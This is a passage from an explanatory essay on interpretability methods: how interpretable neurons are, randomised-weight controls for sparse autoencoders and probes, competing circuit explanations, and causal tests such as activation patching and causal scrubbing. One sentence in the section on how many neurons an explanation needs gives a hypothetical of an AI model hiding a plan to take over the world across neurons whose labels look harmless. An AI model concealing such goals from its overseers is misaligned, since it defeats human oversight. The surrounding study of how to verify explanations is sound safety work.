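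The essay's strongest evidence about image models comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network was too small, this change shouldn't have helped so much.

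Cammarata also varied the size of the improved network by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in the larger versions covered particular kinds of car. Under superposition, we would instead expect the smaller networks to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. However, the evidence covers only one family of image classifiers, and Cammarata himself judged which neurons were readable.

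He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of characters. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's explanation that the decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

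These links make sense in hindsight but are harder to predict. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would hardly guess that it also detects "do it yourself". A neuron's responses can develop in an orderly way and still surprise someone who relies on its label.

### Why 90% is not comparable with 1.7%

Cammarata's 2023 project found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, the essay's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

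The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of interpretable neurons rose. The 2023 figure is based on how well a model could predict how strongly each neuron would fire on each word, using only a description of the neuron written by a language model. The 2026 figures estimate how many neurons have one main job. A neuron might have a single job that is too subtle for a description to predict well, so it would count as interpretable by the 2026 measure but not by the 2023 one. The reverse could happen to a neuron with two unrelated but easily described jobs.

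The unit of counting also changed, from neurons to poles. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, and a pole is one of these two sides. If a neuron responds to ships on its positive side and to tax law on its negative side, counting poles separates the two unrelated topics. The Qwen figure also comes from a newer model.

The 70% figure allows a comparison on the same model, since both projects studied GPT-2 XL. But their definitions still differ, and Cammarata had much better AI tools in 2026. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so the uncertainty comes mostly from what counts as one meaning. According to the essay, the share depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activations, and a single score should serve only as a rough guide. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds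 weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could count as part of one job or as several.

### Objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this loose definition. He said several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him and called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. The essay argues that the exact number of things sharing a neuron matters less than why they share it. If the network treats two things as similar, a neuron that responds to both isn't an arbitrary mixture, even if people would give them different names.

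A single concept for the network can still be hard for people to recognise. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and looks at a direction that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. The researcher might see only a strange mixture of texts. People can also make the opposite mistake and see one concept where the network has several, because a clever enough observer can find something in common between almost any two things. We can't tell which mistake we are making by looking at the texts that activate a neuron, so a proposed meaning needs to predict something new.

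The technical companion paper promised in the essay appeared on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, test neuron descriptions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trace which earlier parts of the model activate a neuron and which later parts use its output, then group the neuron's activity into "modes", each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

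An AI agent then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair, though the figure covers only cases where the neuron fired strongly. Descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These results address Nanda's complaint about definitions better than the essay did,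 because they come from testing predictions that could fail rather than from judging meaning.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

But researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE items do, and used neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in November, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output.

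Each neuron of this type always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation, so it can respond to very different texts and still contribute the same thing. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs because it responds to both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

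### How many neurons an explanation needs

Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and labeling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. Cammarata expects explanations to constrain one another as researchers fill in more of the network, so understanding all of it may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He calls his most optimistic conclusion highly speculative.

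The size of that task depends on how many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied for each token, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Their model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. One expert processes every token, and they left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted that expert too and found that the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons.

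This pseudonymous study then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Within each family of ordinary models, those without experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still goes up:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
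|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

At ten words per neuron, describing every neuron the largest Gemma model needs for one token would take nearly three million words. Readable neurons therefore don't by themselves give people a readable account of a whole model. A circuit for a single behaviour can be far smaller, so this doesn't prevent people from answering narrow questions. The study didn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

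Neurons also make up only part of a language model. Every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, this list has 1,600 numbers per token, while the model has 307,200 neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that a recent parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If the layers were packing extra mechanisms into their neurons, we would expect more pieces.

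On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers could still need something like an SAE for the residual stream. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also expects that no single tool will suit every part of a model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes the neuron layers as already fairly tractable, and expects dictionary-like methods to suit the residual stream and parameter decomposition to suit attention. Researchers explaining a behaviour through the whole model would then have to translate between these units and test each translation separately.

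## Checking that the explanation depends on the trained model

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many spots that a few will match any set of photographs by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods give convincing explanations even of networks that have learned nothing.

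A researcher can check a method for this with a control experiment:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Copy the network and replace the learned weights in the copy with random numbers.
3. Run the whole method again on the copy, with the same data and settings.
4. Report both scores and the difference between them.

Step 3 includes any training the method involves. A probe fitted to the trained network's activations would fail on the random copy simply because the copy's activations are arranged differently. A fair comparison therefore requires a new probe, fitted to the copy in the same way.

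The comparison can show different things depending on which weights the researcher randomises. A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers representing it. If every weight is random, including the embeddings, a difference in scores could come from anything the model learned. If the researcher keeps the embeddings and randomises the rest, the difference shows what the later layers added. Comparing against a partly trained copy shows whether the result was present earlier in training.

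The best-known early use of this control is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some kinds of saliency map barely changed.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to SAEs. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on five versions of the model:

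- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight random, but with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The fifth version shows what failure looks like, since no SAE should find anything readable in it.

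Heap and colleagues scored readability on 100 items from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each item in the usual way. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens activated the item.

In many settings, the trained model and the three untrained versions had similar scores, while the version with random inputs scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations also did not clearly separate trained from untrained models. The gap in readability narrowed as the models grew. This may be why Bricken and colleagues (2023), who studied a one-layer model, found that readability scores did separate trained from random models.

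The readable items in the untrained models were mostly simple. In the model before training, for example, one item responded to the word "papers", and its description was correct. An untrained model can have such an item because "papers" always has the same embedding and the random layers always transform it the same way. In the trained model, by contrast, an item halfway through the layers responded to any number in a street address.

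Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is low when an item responds to a single token and high when its activity is spread over many. In the trained model, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the untrained versions, it tended to be lower and didn't show this rise. High entropy alone is weak evidence, because the version with random inputs had it too. Only the trained model had items that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average readability score doesn't distinguish those items from the simple ones.

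### Why random networks look readable

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage uses only a few of the many possible words and ideas, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions dᵢ in amounts zᵢ, and a layer multiplies it by a matrix of random weights W. Then

$$Wx=W\sum_i z_i d_i=\sum_i z_i\,(Wd_i)$$

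Each feature now has the direction Wdᵢ, but the amounts are the same, so most of them are still 0. An SAE can look for the new directions just as it would the old ones. This calculation leaves out functions such as ReLU, which real layers also contain, but in a small simulation the sparse pattern remained when they were included.

The other possible reason is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed word embeddings through a small random network, SAEs could describe the results with fewer items than the embeddings themselves, at the same accuracy. The researchers leave open which of the two reasons matters more in full-sized models.

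They claim only that a high average score is insufficient evidence that SAEs have learned something from the trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from it. They tested only one family of models on one collection of text. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. That fits the first explanation, because useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't have to be sparse in the input the way words are.

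### Randomising the method instead

Another control leaves the model unchanged and limits what the method can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, the dictionary directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, scored 0.88 compared with 0.90 for readability, and were at least as good for editing single facts in the model.

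That result is weaker than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of something learned at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, and random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE could still point each item much closer to a real feature than chance would. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. These measures therefore do respond to learning, though less than one would hope.

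Using a single dictionary item to find a concept such as positive sentiment was a worse test. In one setting, SAEs with completely fixed directions and ordinary SAEs both scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of items will contain some that match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

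They also ran a control in which they built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, some common and some rare, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so a good reconstruction is little evidence that an SAE has found a rare feature that a safety team might care about.

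### Putting an error bar on an explanation

A single random copy may score unusually high or low, so one comparison isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers see only a sample of the network's activity, so they should report how uncertain the result is and which alternative it rules out.

The simplest alternative, or null hypothesis, is that random computation could have produced the result. To test it, the researcher makes B random copies, runs the method on each, and counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network:

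$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

A small p means that random networks rarely do this well. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold, even with few copies.

Suppose a probe classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and half the reviews are positive. It reaches 80% accuracy on a trained model and 74% on a copy with random weights. Guessing would get 50%, so the probe beats guessing by 30 points on the trained model. But it also beats guessing by 24 points on the random copy, which leaves 6 points as possible evidence that the model learned something.

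If each score comes from 1,000 reviews, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 points, so the 6 points are probably not an accident of which reviews the researcher chose. They could still be an accident of which random weights the copy received. Suppose the researcher makes 20 copies and their average is again 74%. The conclusion depends on how much they vary:

| Range of the 20 scores | Copies at 80% or above | p |
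|---|---|---|
| 71% to 77% | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 66% to 82% | 3 | 4/21 = 0.19 |

In the first row, the trained model does better than every copy, and the result just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. In the second row, 80% is an ordinary score for a random network.

The problem in the salmon study recurs if the researcher repeats the test on 12 layers and reports the best one. Even if training had added nothing, the chance that at least one layer passed could be as high as 46% if the layers were independent. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 12, which lowers it to about 0.004. Twenty copies are too few to produce a p-value that small, but 239 are enough.

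Real probes can fare worse than the invented one. *The Dead Salmons* reports a test that compared sentiment probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 100 random copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, yet none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. A probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews from any network that represents different words differently, even a random one.

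When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still carry the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and random layers pass it on. The test measures what training added, so a high p is no evidence that a property is absent. Even when p is low, the network may not use the property.

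A third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M's activations. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the last layer, this figure had fallen to about 38% in the random copies and risen slightly in the trained model. A researcher who compared the trained model's last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with location information that was mostly in the embeddings.

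### When several explanations pass

Random copies can't help a researcher choose between two explanations of the same trained network that fit equally well. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the evidence, in principle, allows only one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that common tests of circuits don't make the explanation identifiable, even for a tiny network.

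They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They then tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits gave perfect results. Next, they looked for a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that each unit in a circuit might carry out, and accepted any reading consistent with the activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

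They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for parts of the network that might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Some explanations counted separately in the study are nearly the same. In another XOR network, one explanation combines "at least one input is on" with "not both are on", while a second combines "neither is on" with "both are on". The two explanations use the same units and express the same logic, so the raw totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Other differences are real; in the same network, for example, either of two units could be the one that signals "at least one input is on".

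As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer competing explanations than these small networks suggest. Nobody has shown that they do, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects competing explanations to disappear at scale should demonstrate why.

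Choosing the smallest circuit often leaves a tie. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and turns its output on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A, only B or both gives the right outputs. The two single-unit circuits are tied for smallest, and no simplicity rule can separate them because they have the same structure. The choice matters in practice because someone who believed in the A-only circuit might disable A to stop the behaviour, but B would still turn the output on.

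Researchers can distinguish the candidate circuits by intervening on the units. If they force A on while the input is off, the network's output turns on, but the B-only circuit predicts that it stays off. Forcing B on refutes the A-only circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both units fits the results. In a large network, it is much harder to know which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

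Méloux and colleagues suggest a related criterion from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. An explanation would have to account for the parts it leaves out and justify leaving them out. The A-only circuit fails this criterion because nothing justifies omitting B. They also recommend combining several kinds of test, because an explanation that passes many is more trustworthy than one that scores perfectly on a single measure.

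If several explanations remain, the researcher can report all of them, or only what they have in common. Any of them will do for some purposes, such as predicting outputs on familiar inputs, but predicting those outputs is not enough for assurance. It can also help to ask a narrower question, such as what happens to the output if we switch off A. In the network with two copies, the answer is that the output doesn't change, even though there is no single answer to which unit contains the mechanism.

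## Testing the explanation by changing the network

In a causal test, the researcher uses an explanation to predict how the output will change if part of the network is changed, then makes the change and compares the result with the prediction. A simple version is to switch off one unit. This kind of test can show what the network uses, provided the prediction was made before the result was known and could have been wrong, whereas probes and labels show only what an activation correlates with.

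### Removing, replacing and amplifying a unit

Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activation to 0 or to its average. Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the one it had on another input. Steering adds to or subtracts from an activation to make a feature stronger or weaker than the input would make it.

The XOR network is small enough that we can try all three on it. Its first unit, h₁, counts the inputs that are on. Its second, h₂, is active only when both are on, and the output is ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂).

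| Change | Input | Normal output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: set h₂ to 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Patching: give h₂ the value it has on (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 |
| Steering: add 0.25 to h₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

We should expect all three results if h₂ is what cancels the count. The results also refute the claim that the network detects "both inputs are on" from h₁ alone, as a probe can. If it did, ablating h₂ would have left the output for (1, 1) at 0.

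Steering allows especially detailed predictions because the researcher can vary the amount added. On the input (0, 1), adding 0.1 to h₂ should lower the output by 0.2. Adding 0.5 should lower the output to 0, and adding more should make no further difference because ReLU never goes below 0.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Predictions about a language model are rarely this exact, so researchers need scores for how close they come. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined three such scores and applied them to a circuit in GPT-2 small, which is tiny by today's standards.

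The circuit's task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, including some with supporting roles.

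The researchers measured performance using logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

Activation patching was used to test whether the middle heads carry the repeated name itself, the position where it first appeared, or both. Patching in the wrong position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Patching in the wrong name lowered it only to 1.77. If the two effects add, reversing both signals should give 3.55 − 4.54 − 1.78 = −2.77. The measured value was −3.16, so adding the effects is a good approximation.

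### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They defined faithfulness by the gap

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This kind of faithfulness is narrower than the earlier requirement because it compares only outputs.

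A circuit can be faithful and still omit a duplicate mechanism. In the network with two copies of its input, A and B, the A-only circuit gives every right answer. The omission appears only when we remove A from both the circuit and the network, because the network still works and the circuit doesn't. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay similar whichever set K of the circuit's parts we remove from both:

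$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{should be small for every } K\subseteq C$$

Even if we treat each head as a single part, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many for the researchers to test them all. They first removed random sets and then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and the gaps were small. Then they built sets one head at a time, each time adding whichever of a few randomly chosen heads made the gap largest. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so someone using the circuit to predict the effect of removing those heads could be wrong by that much.

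Minimality requires every part to contribute something. For each part v, the researcher looks for a set K of other parts whose removal makes v's contribution visible:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{should be large for some } K$$

For example, four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The circuit scores 1.01 with three of them removed and 0.24 with all four removed, so the fourth head's minimality score is 0.77, or 22% of 3.56. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%, but the weakest only just reached it, as removing it lowered the circuit's score from 0.45 to 0.41.

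The circuit therefore did worst on completeness. Faithfulness alone is a poor guide, as a simpler circuit of 13 heads shows. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so all these scores were also measured with the model's neuron layers intact. When they removed every neuron layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore achieve the 87% with the help of all the neurons, whose role the circuit doesn't explain.

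The researchers also tested the explanation on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When they repeated John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone doesn't account for the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

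### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation, which must state what information each part of the network carries. The researcher replaces each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input for which that information is the same, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the claim is that h₁ in the XOR network carries only whether at least one input is on, then on (0, 1) we may take h₁ from (1, 1), where it is 2. The output becomes 2 instead of 1, which refutes the claim. If the claim is that h₁ counts the inputs that are on, the only other input we may use is (1, 0), and the output stays correct. Passing the test is weak evidence when an explanation allows few replacements. A claim that every detail of the input matters to h₁ would allow none, so it could never fail.

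### Unusual values and changing scores

A change can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. On the four inputs in its table, the XOR network has h₂ = 1 only when h₁ = 2. The patching test above combined h₂ = 1 with h₁ = 1, values that each occur on those inputs but never together. This does no harm in a network whose formula we know. In a language model, the result may reflect how the model reacts to a strange state rather than how it normally works.

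The choice of replacement can also change which part looks important. Over the four inputs, h₁ averages 1 and h₂ averages 0.25. Here are the outputs when we ablate each unit with zero and with its average:

| Change | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| h₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₁ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
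| h₂ set to 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Removing h₁ does more damage than removing h₂ when the removed unit is set to zero, but less when it is set to its average. Part of the reason is that h₂ is always 0 or 1 on these inputs, so its average of 0.25 is not a neutral value. The result also depends on how damage is measured, since h₂ is the more important unit in both cases under average squared error.

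Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a constant. They replaced outputs with averages instead. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, since every sentence repeats one, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. An ablation score means little unless researchers report which sentences they averaged over.

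### Backup parts

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Eight other heads, which normally contribute little, replaced much of their contribution. One head that normally lowers the right name's score began to raise it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this robustness comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

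A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Path patching, another technique from the same study, measures a head's direct contribution. It changes what the head sends to chosen later parts while holding the other heads at their original outputs, so backup heads can't respond. Someone who plans to disable the head also needs the ordinary ablation, because the backups will respond when the head is disabled.

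### When the mapping does the work

These tests assume that the researcher knows which part to change, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Causal abstraction allows for this by letting the researcher translate activations into the variables of a simple algorithm. A test goes as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the giver in the sentence is the first or the second person named.
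2. Use a reversible function, the alignment map, to rewrite a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, and assign some of these to the variable.
3. Copy those numbers from a run on one input into a run on another, convert the list back into an activation, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. Researchers usually train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, so the map itself may perform the computation that they attribute to the network.

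Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task. One assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the later layers produce that output.

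The XOR network violates that assumption because its first layer has identical activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If an algorithm stores whether the first input is on, copying that variable from (0, 1) should have a different effect from copying it from (1, 0). But any map gives the same output for identical activations, so a causal test can refute the algorithm.

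The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but experiments found the same problem in untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like those about Mary and John. Using a complicated map, they matched the algorithm to randomly initialised models with 100% accuracy. On a simpler task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, the match to a small random network was over 80% accurate. Matching an algorithm this way badly fails the randomised-weight control, because the networks had learned nothing.

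A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activation, gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model, its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the variable linearly. A linear map may miss a variable that a network stores in a more complicated way, but a map powerful enough to find it may also appear to find variables the network doesn't represent.

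*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this problem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. Requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect was supposed to solve this, but the results with random networks suggest that this requirement alone isn't enough.

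Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can join causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its experiments, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the network may still contain it in another form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented.

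One check did reveal a problem with the complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on sentences with different names. A map that has found the model's own mechanism should work for any names the model can handle.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose two conditions that cover many of these failures. Agreement means that the explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance ξ:

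$$|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$$

Here Δℓ is the measured change in an output's logit, and the version with a hat is the change predicted without running the altered network. Validity means that training prepared the model for the kind of change the test makes. The patched XOR network satisfied agreement, since the prediction was exactly right, but not validity, since the combination of values was outside normal use. Most tests on ordinary models don't strictly satisfy validity. For example, GPT-2 small was never trained with its heads fixed at their averages.

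Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a language model called Steerling-8B to satisfy both conditions. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a tester can remove a word by masking it without creating an unfamiliar input. Just before the output, the model's activation passes through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. Each logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept explains.

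Suppose the logit for "basil" is 5, with 3 from "Italian cooking", 1.5 from "gardening" and a remainder of 0.5. Because the logit is a sum, removing "Italian cooking" must lower it to 2. The predicted and actual effects of changes at this layer therefore agree perfectly by design. A valid test still uses only amounts of a concept that occur in practice, which rules out amplifying "Italian cooking" far beyond anything the model has produced.

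In the company's own tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also trained smaller versions of the design, using amounts of computing power that varied by a factor of about 1,000. It found that the performance lost by adding the concept layer didn't grow with scale, and that the larger versions predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder.

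The guarantee covers how concepts produce the output but not why the earlier layers activate those concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. A concept's label can also be incomplete. If the "sports" concept also carries information about gender, removing it still has exactly the predicted effect, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand why. Masking words one at a time can also miss important words when other words make up for the masked one.

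### Where causal claims succeed and fail

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong. "This feature represents refusal" isn't falsifiable until its author specifies what should happen when someone changes the feature, and on which inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that without falsifiable claims, researchers can't use interpretability to fix models reliably.

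They find the clearest successes where a change had a specific, useful effect. Concept bottleneck models, an earlier design that also makes predictions through labelled concepts, predicted knee arthritis from X-rays significantly better after experts corrected them. In another case, a model did better on coding tasks involving regular expressions (patterns for searching text) after researchers adjusted related SAE features. The X-ray approach depends on concepts that experts chose for one task, so it doesn't transfer easily to others.

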